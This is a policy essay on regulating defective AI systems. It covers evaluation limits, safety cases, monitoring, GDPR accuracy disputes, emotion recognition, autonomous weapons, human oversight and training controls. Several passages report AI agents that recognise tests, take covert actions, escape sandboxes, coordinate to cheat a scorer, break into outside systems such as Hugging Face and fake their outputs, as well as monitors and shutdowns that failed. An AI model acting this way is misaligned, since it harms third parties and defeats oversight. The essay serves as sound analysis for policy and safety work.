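The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use, which changes after launch. For example, patients may begin to ask about a new drug, or the company may connect the chatbot to a new tool. OpenAI met a version of this problem when it gave its staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends that regulators require continually repeated evaluations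 for specific uses, which would catch such changes sooner than a single test before launch.

Hostile users are a bigger problem for the calculation because they do not pick their questions at random. If a model fails once in a million random attempts, an attacker who guessed at random, sending ten automated messages a second, would get one failure in about 28 hours on average. A skilled attacker would search for weak points instead. Testers can hire their own attackers, which is known as red-teaming, but if those attackers find nothing, the regulator learns only that they did not succeed in the time they had.

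### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen once programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming them to do so. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term need not imply consciousness. The concern is that a model will behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also increased the model's awareness of its situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*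 (2026) describes some direct evidence of this from the same research, in which inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly.

More recent models are good at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, its four open-source models would pick out the test 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On some of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview together gave an average probability above 83% that a transcript came from a test. Because the researchers asked the question, these figures do not show how often a model considers it unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations.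 That figure can miss cases where the model recognized a test without saying so.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews work finding that models that mention a test often behave more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary finding, that a reasoning model's remarks about being in a test have little effect on what it does. The size and even the direction of the effect vary between models, so a regulator cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In one case an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

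*The Evaluation Differential* suggests that developers should make narrower claims. A company could say that its model did not deceive anyone in a particular set of tests, and report any signs that the model recognised that it was being tested, without claiming that the model is honest in general.

Failed tests are easier to interpret than passed ones. A tester learns something important when a model misbehaves despite having every reason to behave well. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found more deception than in the previous model, and a tendency to push ahead without asking the user's permission. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the reasons compelling. Regulators can therefore be more confident in refusing a model that failed than in approving one that passed.

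### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people. A safety case lets a developer combine several kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough alone.

For the medical chatbot, the main claim might be that patients will almost never receive a dangerous dose. The company could support it with 3,000 clean answers from a random sample, a separate program that blocks any dose above the legal maximum, and weekly checks by pharmacists after launch. A reviewer could challenge each part, for instance by asking whether the sample included answers to parents of small children.

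*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. This becomes harder to show as models improve. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or deliberately underperform on tests. They could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous, so they would have to argue from its safeguards or its motives. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, although questions about how to apply them remain open.

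In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based form of fine-tuning. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

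Mowshowitz thinks that full compliance with OpenAI's list would put the industry far ahead of its current practice, but he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. If developers count only successful attempts, a model that keeps trying to escape could have a clean record until its containment fails.

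OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The bodies that may examine these decisions are the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law that relied on safety cases would need an outside reviewer with enough access to find a case's weak points and the power to reject it.

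### What interpretability can add

Stanovsky and colleagues accept that a breakthrough is possible in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A causal theory of how models reach their answers would let testers generalise from a few cases, as crash engineers do. Nobody has such a theory, but researchers can already use some of what they see inside a model.

OpenAI monitors some of its models by reading their activations, the numerical values that a network's units take on as it processes text. It runs classifiers, programs that sort these values into normal and suspicious patterns, on every chunk of text these models produce. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.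 The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

Activations may also help regulators assess models that recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. A regulator could use the technique to see how a model acts when it does not detect a test. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, and an inspector of a commercial model would not. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which the law would have to grant.

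A classifier has its own error rate, and measuring it requires the same sampling methods as any other test. A classifier can strengthen a safety case, but it does not provide the causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing.

### Who has to prove what

The same test results can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose the medical chatbot has given 3,000 answers in a fair test, all of them safe. If the state has to show that the chatbot is dangerous, it has no evidence and the product goes on sale. If the company has to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, these results are enough. If the limit is one in a million, the company needs another 2,997,000 safe answers. If it has to prove that a dangerous answer is impossible, no number of trials will be enough, so the testing rule works as a ban.

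Testing may be unable to show that a model meets even a numerical limit on the risk of loss of control. Testers cannot safely stage such an event, and a model might detect a simulation and behave differently in it. A law requiring developers to prove that a frontier model would never escape control would, for now, prohibit every model it covered. If regulators instead had to prove that a model would escape, they could rarely stop one before it did harm.

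OpenAI has taken on the burden of proof at least once. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company set the standard and would decide when it had met it. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Florida's attorney general wants a stricter rule and has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its guardrails. The length of that halt would depend on what the third party accepted as proof.

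It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers because they hold the model and its training records, and employ the staff who understand it best. Drug manufacturers already have a similar duty. The main drawback is that a strict standard keeps some useful products off the market only because there is too little evidence that they are safe. Such a standard is easier to justify when the possible harm is irreversible than when a company can correct its mistakes and compensate the victims.

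If a statute only requires a model to be "safe", the agency that interprets the word decides what evidence is sufficient. Officials could turn the rule into a ban by demanding certainty, or into a formality by accepting a good benchmark score, without a new vote by the legislature. To decide this themselves, lawmakers would have to specify the failure rate or type of evidence that is sufficient, the test conditions, and what happens to a model when the evidence is inconclusive.

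## Rules that work around a defect: restricted uses, human approval and other designs

When nobody can remove a defect from a useful product, lawmakers can still limit the harm it causes. They can bar the product from settings where its errors do the most harm, require a person to approve its output, or require a different design. The European Union (EU) has already faced this problem with chatbots that generate false information about people and with software marketed as able to read emotions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to make a similar choice about weapons.

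### False statements about real people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates ChatGPT by several years, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Under Article 5(1)(d), they must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for their purpose. A bank can comply by changing one entry in its customer database, but a language model has no single entry to change because training spreads what it learns across billions of weights.

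In April 2024 the Vienna privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for its founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said it was impossible to do so, according to TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company's defence that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a system that cannot produce accurate results must not be used to generate data about individuals. On her reading, the legal duty of accuracy would ban every current chatbot from answering questions about people, since all of them sometimes invent facts.

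noyb's second complaint concerned a more harmful error. When a Norwegian, Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it produced a story in which he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, along with details that resembled his real life (noyb, *AI hallucinations*, 2025). The group wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since connected ChatGPT to online search. OpenAI can delete one output and make a particular falsehood rarer, but no known method would let it comply with an order to eliminate inaccurate results altogether.

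European regulators have taken a position between these two. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT. In its report of May 2024, the task force accepted that the model may make things up "due to the probabilistic nature of the system" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024)). But it said that OpenAI's warnings to users, though helpful, were not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle (Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024)), and that a company cannot plead technical impossibility. It also said that users are likely to believe the answers whatever the purpose of the training. This responds to a possible defence, since the GDPR judges accuracy by purpose and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT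 exists to produce plausible text, not facts. The task force's views were preliminary and did not settle what would satisfy the accuracy principle.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, came closest to a ruling. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) describes its November 2024 decision, which fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches other than inaccuracy, such as failing to identify a legal basis for training and to check users' ages. On accuracy, the Garante considered OpenAI's countermeasures: removing some inaccurate material from the training data, teaching models to refuse sensitive questions about individuals, and letting users report errors. It still classed the accuracy breach as continuing. By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, and the GDPR gives cross-border cases to the regulator in the company's main EU location, so the Garante sent the accuracy file to Ireland.

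In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine, ruling that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland once the Irish subsidiary was recognised. The court did not examine the alleged breaches (ADVANT Nctm, *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order*, 2026). *Establish, Then Escape* argues that the court's reasoning on jurisdiction is unpersuasive and leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT launched.

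Both of noyb's complaints are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Schrems case reached its complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in late October 2026. The Holmen case was pending a month later. The Commission may also have to decide whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement reads as fact or as fiction.

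An Irish settlement of a different complaint suggests a possible partial remedy. A user in the Netherlands asked for all the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that its training data has no index of people, so it could search for an email address but not find every passage that mentioned the user. OpenAI promised to filter the user's verified data out of future training runs. The user said they were still dissatisfied but then did not reply to the Commission's last letter, and the Commission closed the case. The settlement is a weak precedent for complaints about accuracy, because removing a person's data from training does not stop a model from inventing facts about that person.

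Pressure worked better on things OpenAI could change. After Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). These changes did not make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

### Emotion readers and "appropriate" accuracy

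Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's 2024 AI Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions, but only in workplaces and educational institutions, and with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, raises doubts about the scientific basis of such systems, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It lists "limited reliability" among the systems' key shortcomings.

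Better software may not help, because the face may not contain the information needed to identify an emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when angry, and also scowl when they are not angry. Even a perfect scowl detector would therefore miss most anger and misclassify some people as angry when they were only concentrating.

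Yet unreliability was not the only reason for the ban, since the Act permits the same technology elsewhere. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, Article 5 bars a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' emotions but not its customers'. Recital 44 attributes the difference to the power that employers and schools have over the people they monitor. An employee whom the software wrongly marks as hostile may lose a promotion and never learn why, while a customer can hang up. The ban does not lapse if the science improves, although the Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year.

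Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk", along with uses such as screening job applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate to an "appropriate" level, for which it sets no figure, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level.

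The word "appropriate" allows a system with a permanent defect to stay on the market, which an unqualified duty of accuracy would not. It also leaves whoever applies the word, rather than the legislature, to decide how much error is acceptable. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system, so the company selling an applicant-screening tool is the first to decide how many good applicants the tool may wrongly reject.

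### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will strike, or when and where.

All autonomous weapons have this defect to some degree, but the ICRC does not propose to ban them all. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* sets out its May 2021 recommendations to states. It recommends that they prohibit unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also prohibit weapons that target people. States would regulate the rest by limiting their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which armed forces deploy them. A ship's defence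 system that fires only at incoming missiles could remain legal under these rules, since its operator knows what it will fire at, though not when.

The line between the two groups is hard to draw. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, gave control by machine learning as an example of what to prohibit, calling it "fundamentally unpredictable software", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Taken literally, their example could cover the ship's defence system if a neural network identified the missiles. A treaty would have to specify how predictable a weapon must be, and in what conditions. Its inspectors would need test evidence that is hard to obtain for any neural network, and an enemy would be trying to create conditions the testers had not foreseen.

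Russia and other opponents of a treaty say that existing law is enough. The ICRC (2025) agrees that the laws of war already prohibit certain autonomous weapons, but argues in its submission to the UN Secretary-General that those laws leave some humanitarian and legal questions unanswered.

### Why one defect leads to a ban and another to a duty

None of these rules depends on proof that the defect is permanent, which is encouraging for lawmakers because such proofs are scarce. The EU banned emotion recognition at work because of serious scientific doubt, and the ICRC's proposal would apply to an unpredictable weapon even if engineers might make it predictable in ten years.

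The severity of the harm and the victim's ability to avoid it matter more. A person whom a weapon strikes by mistake has no remedy, and an employee has little power to refuse an employer's camera. A false ChatGPT biography may also seriously harm someone, but a correction or a filter can limit the damage, and millions of people use the same product for unrelated purposes. It also matters whether lawmakers can isolate the dangerous use. The AI Act can ban emotion recognition in offices while allowing it in clinics, but nobody can separate a general chatbot's answers about people from its other work as easily.

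By these standards, the medical chatbot that sometimes invents a dose falls in the middle. A wrong dose can kill, which is a reason to ban unsupervised advice. But only a small, recognisable share of its answers include doses, so the law can require a pharmacist to approve just those.

### When human approval catches errors

Approval helps only if the pharmacist notices the wrong dose. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 27 radiologists would notice similar errors. Each radiologist classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

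| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. In the experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A product on sale should be wrong less often, but that may make its errors harder for a reviewer to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

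Suppose pharmacists behaved in the same way when checking 10,000 answers from a chatbot with a 1% error rate. Of the 100 wrong answers, 30 would reach patients. Requiring the pharmacists' approval would still remove 70% of the errors, but a regulator who assumed the 7% miss rate would expect only seven wrong answers to reach patients.

Reviewers also put in less effort when they trust the machine. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs using AI of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with worse AI, because they spent less time on each CV and were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendation. A law that relies on human approval could therefore become less protective as the AI improves.

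Better procedures can restore some of the protection that human approval is meant to provide. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a simulated AI assistant for choosing healthier ingredients. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the assistant's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who immediately received the suggestion with an explanation. The most protective procedures were also the least popular. A pharmacist who works out every dose before looking at the chatbot's answer will catch more errors, but the chatbot then saves hardly any time, which gives the company a motive to drop the procedure.

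Article 14 of the AI Act partly addresses this. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. When a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But being aware of the tendency is a modest safeguard, and a second reviewer who knows a colleague has already agreed may add little protection.

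*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. Green also finds that having a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its mistakes to a junior employee. He would require an agency to show that oversight works before it adopts the system. His criticism applies directly to the human oversight that Stanovsky and colleagues propose for medicine and border control.

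Green's condition is practical enough to put into a statute. The health company could add known wrong doses to the pharmacists' queue, much as airports show screeners false images of weapons, and report how many the pharmacists catch. The results would probably be good for doses, because a pharmacist can check each one against a reference book in seconds, but poor for a long summary of a patient's history, because checking it means reading the whole file again. No approval rule can protect against a system that acts faster than people can read, such as a missile defence or an AI agent that takes thousands of steps an hour.

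### Requiring a different architecture

If people cannot check the output reliably, the law could require a design that makes checking easier or dangerous behaviour less likely. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the most ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework adds three parts to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier must prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a pump that delivers a drug, the world model would describe how the drug builds up in the blood, and the specification would set a maximum concentration. The verifier would have to prove that no sequence of doses the AI could choose would push the concentration above that maximum.

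The method works on small systems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier called *Reluplex* and applied it to 45 neural networks designed to keep aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 ReLUs, the on-off units that can make verification slow. The verifier proved several safety properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on some. Frontier models are vastly larger, but the framework does not always require verifying the AI itself. It may be enough to verify each plan the AI proposes, or a simpler controller that takes over when a plan fails.

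A more serious difficulty than size is that a proof covers only the world model. If the pump's model assumes healthy kidneys, the guarantee does not hold for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Dickson's main argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that nobody can model biology or human society in enough detail to prove that an AI will not cause harm through them. The framework therefore suits machines with well-understood physics much better than a public chatbot, for which nobody can even write the specification.

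Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would instead remove the system's ability to pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories according to how well the data support them. The system reports probabilities and takes no actions. It could also guard an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. For example, if two equally well-supported theories put the risk at 0% and 10%, the estimate would be 5%, and a 1% limit would block the action.

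The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not test a complete system. Critics mainly object that the restriction is easy to undo. Anyone could ask the Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, and a short program could run that loop automatically. A law would have to forbid the loop as well as the agent. Developers earn much of their money from products that work this way.

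Both proposals aim for systems that remain safe as they become more capable, whereas *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance*, a forum post from around the end of 2024, suggests requiring systems that cannot become very capable. The post's guess is that limits on computation will stop working in 10 to 20 years, because chips and algorithms keep improving, small and cheap devices may one day run human-level AI, and inspectors cannot watch every device. It proposes finding a "tuned dead end", an architecture that is useful but stops improving somewhere below human intelligence, and making it compulsory for general-purpose AI above a certain amount of computation. Developers could experiment freely within the architecture, because small improvements would never take them past its ceiling. To go further, they would have to start again with a different design, which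 inspectors might recognise from how it used its chips.

The dead-end architecture would also have to be cheaper than deep learning at the levels it could reach, or companies would resist switching to it. It could store any number of facts and specific skills, but its general ability to combine them would stay limited. The evidence that such an architecture exists is indirect. Some older statistical methods use data efficiently but never grew into anything like a modern chatbot. The post suggests building a language model from decision trees to see where it stops improving, but says the result would probably be too poor to reveal much.

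The post's author raises the most damaging objections. A developer could run a forbidden neural network more slowly on ordinary processors, where inspectors would not look for it. In a note added months later, the author also concluded that current language models probably already learn quite efficiently from their data, so a dead-end architecture could not beat them on cost as the author had hoped. The ceiling would also be hard to choose, because small additions have often removed supposed limits. The post briefly considers permitting only pure language models, without the step-by-step search of newer systems, on the theory that they would never reach human-level intelligence. Lawmakers could not be sure that this architecture was a dead end until developers had spent years trying to get past its limits.

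No developer can yet build a frontier model to any of these designs, so a statute that required one today would halt frontier development until the research was finished. Lawmakers who do not intend to halt it could instead make approval easier for developers who extend proof beyond narrow components such as a dose cap.

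## Controlling training instead of deployment: the case for and against

A rule on deployment keeps a defective model away from the public while its developer goes on improving it. Stopping frontier training would cost much more, so people who want to stop it have to show that release is too late to act. Their argument has four premises:

- scaling increases what models can do faster than researchers learn to control them;
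- a model can do harm during training or internal use;
- nobody can recall a model's weights once someone has stolen or published them;
- a system able to overpower its makers would give them no second try.

### The argument for stopping early

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, defends the premise that control of AI is falling behind capability in the magazine Persuasion (June 2026). He cites Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model, and he sees no technical way for humans to keep control of AI vastly more capable than they are. But the 3% figure is an estimate of present understanding, which doesn't establish a trend. Because control has no measure comparable to the benchmarks that track capability from month to month, the claim that it is falling behind remains a judgement.

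The premise about weights matters because a thief could steal a model before its release and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the worst outcome could not be undone. He quotes a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, American researchers who campaign for a halt, put the same premise in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aircraft makers learn from crashes, and regulators learned from thalidomide, but people could apply the lessons of an AI disaster only if they were still in control afterwards.

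Hunt wants governments to impose the halt because each company speeds ahead for fear of its competitors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. That is true only if researchers would make no useful progress on control in the extra time.

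### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Three sets of incidents in 2026 provide evidence on whether models can do harm before release. The largest began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. The agents got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and used it to help one another cheat. Some then looked for help outside the company and broke into Hugging Face.

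OpenAI let in two outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned in six days at the company. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

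Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They had read a public description of the test and inferred that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve any scores. The test also gave the agents little reason to stop. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

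The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

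The behaviour began in training. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in July did not know its extent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a law triggered by deployment would not have applied to it.

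Afterwards, OpenAI locked away that model's weights. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI says securing its research environments has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which one of its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, the model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation, with three organisations affected in total.

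The models' task was to find secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

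The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped when it found that its target was unconnected with the exercise. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

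Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

### A training run in September

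On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run had to find information about a blogger from a set of clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent sent a test question, received an answer and then sent 18 more.

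The questions were harmless, but the episode tested OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe. That argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and staff were unsure whether to stop the run. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

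OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

### Poor containment or a built-in limit?

Much of this looks like ordinary carelessness. Anthropic says its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models did what the test asked while mistaken about where they were. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the incidents. OpenAI also ran its July test without the protections it gives customers. It later found that its standard customer set-up could reduce the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current system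 for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

These figures come only from OpenAI, because its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the quality of its safeguards from their investigation. OpenAI had also tuned its monitor to the behaviour it already knew about, so the monitor's success in a replay is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. As a rough illustration, cutting 700 attackers a hundredfold would still leave seven, and one agent that finds a way in can share it with the others.

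OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, CyberScoop reports. During one training run that contributed to the July model, elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common, and the training rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI believes the messages began as a side effect of teaching other agents to work in teams. These causes all lie in what the developer chose to reward, which it can change without changing the architecture. OpenAI now gives models credit for recognising a broken task and stopping.

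The September episode is harder to explain this way, because the rewards in that run already penalised what the agent did. This is consistent with the view that training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it. But the model was still in training, and one episode cannot show that a longer run would have failed too.

The July agents also behaved inconsistently, although most were copies of a single model. Some read the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. An inspector who had watched only those agents would have passed the model. An inspector could not have relied entirely on the records either, because over 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained output that an agent had deliberately faked. In every case they saw, the agent was testing the technique and the fake was easy to notice.

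According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs produced such behaviour, and whether a developer's remedies would reliably fix the cause. Until someone does this, the incidents are evidence of bad containment and badly chosen rewards, but they do not prove a fundamental limit.

Ordinary rules could therefore have prevented most of the damage. A law could require developers to confirm that a sandbox is sealed, monitor every test and training run in which a model uses tools, check that the shutdown works, and name someone with the authority to use it. But these rules would have to apply inside the laboratory, months before a model is released or even if it never is.

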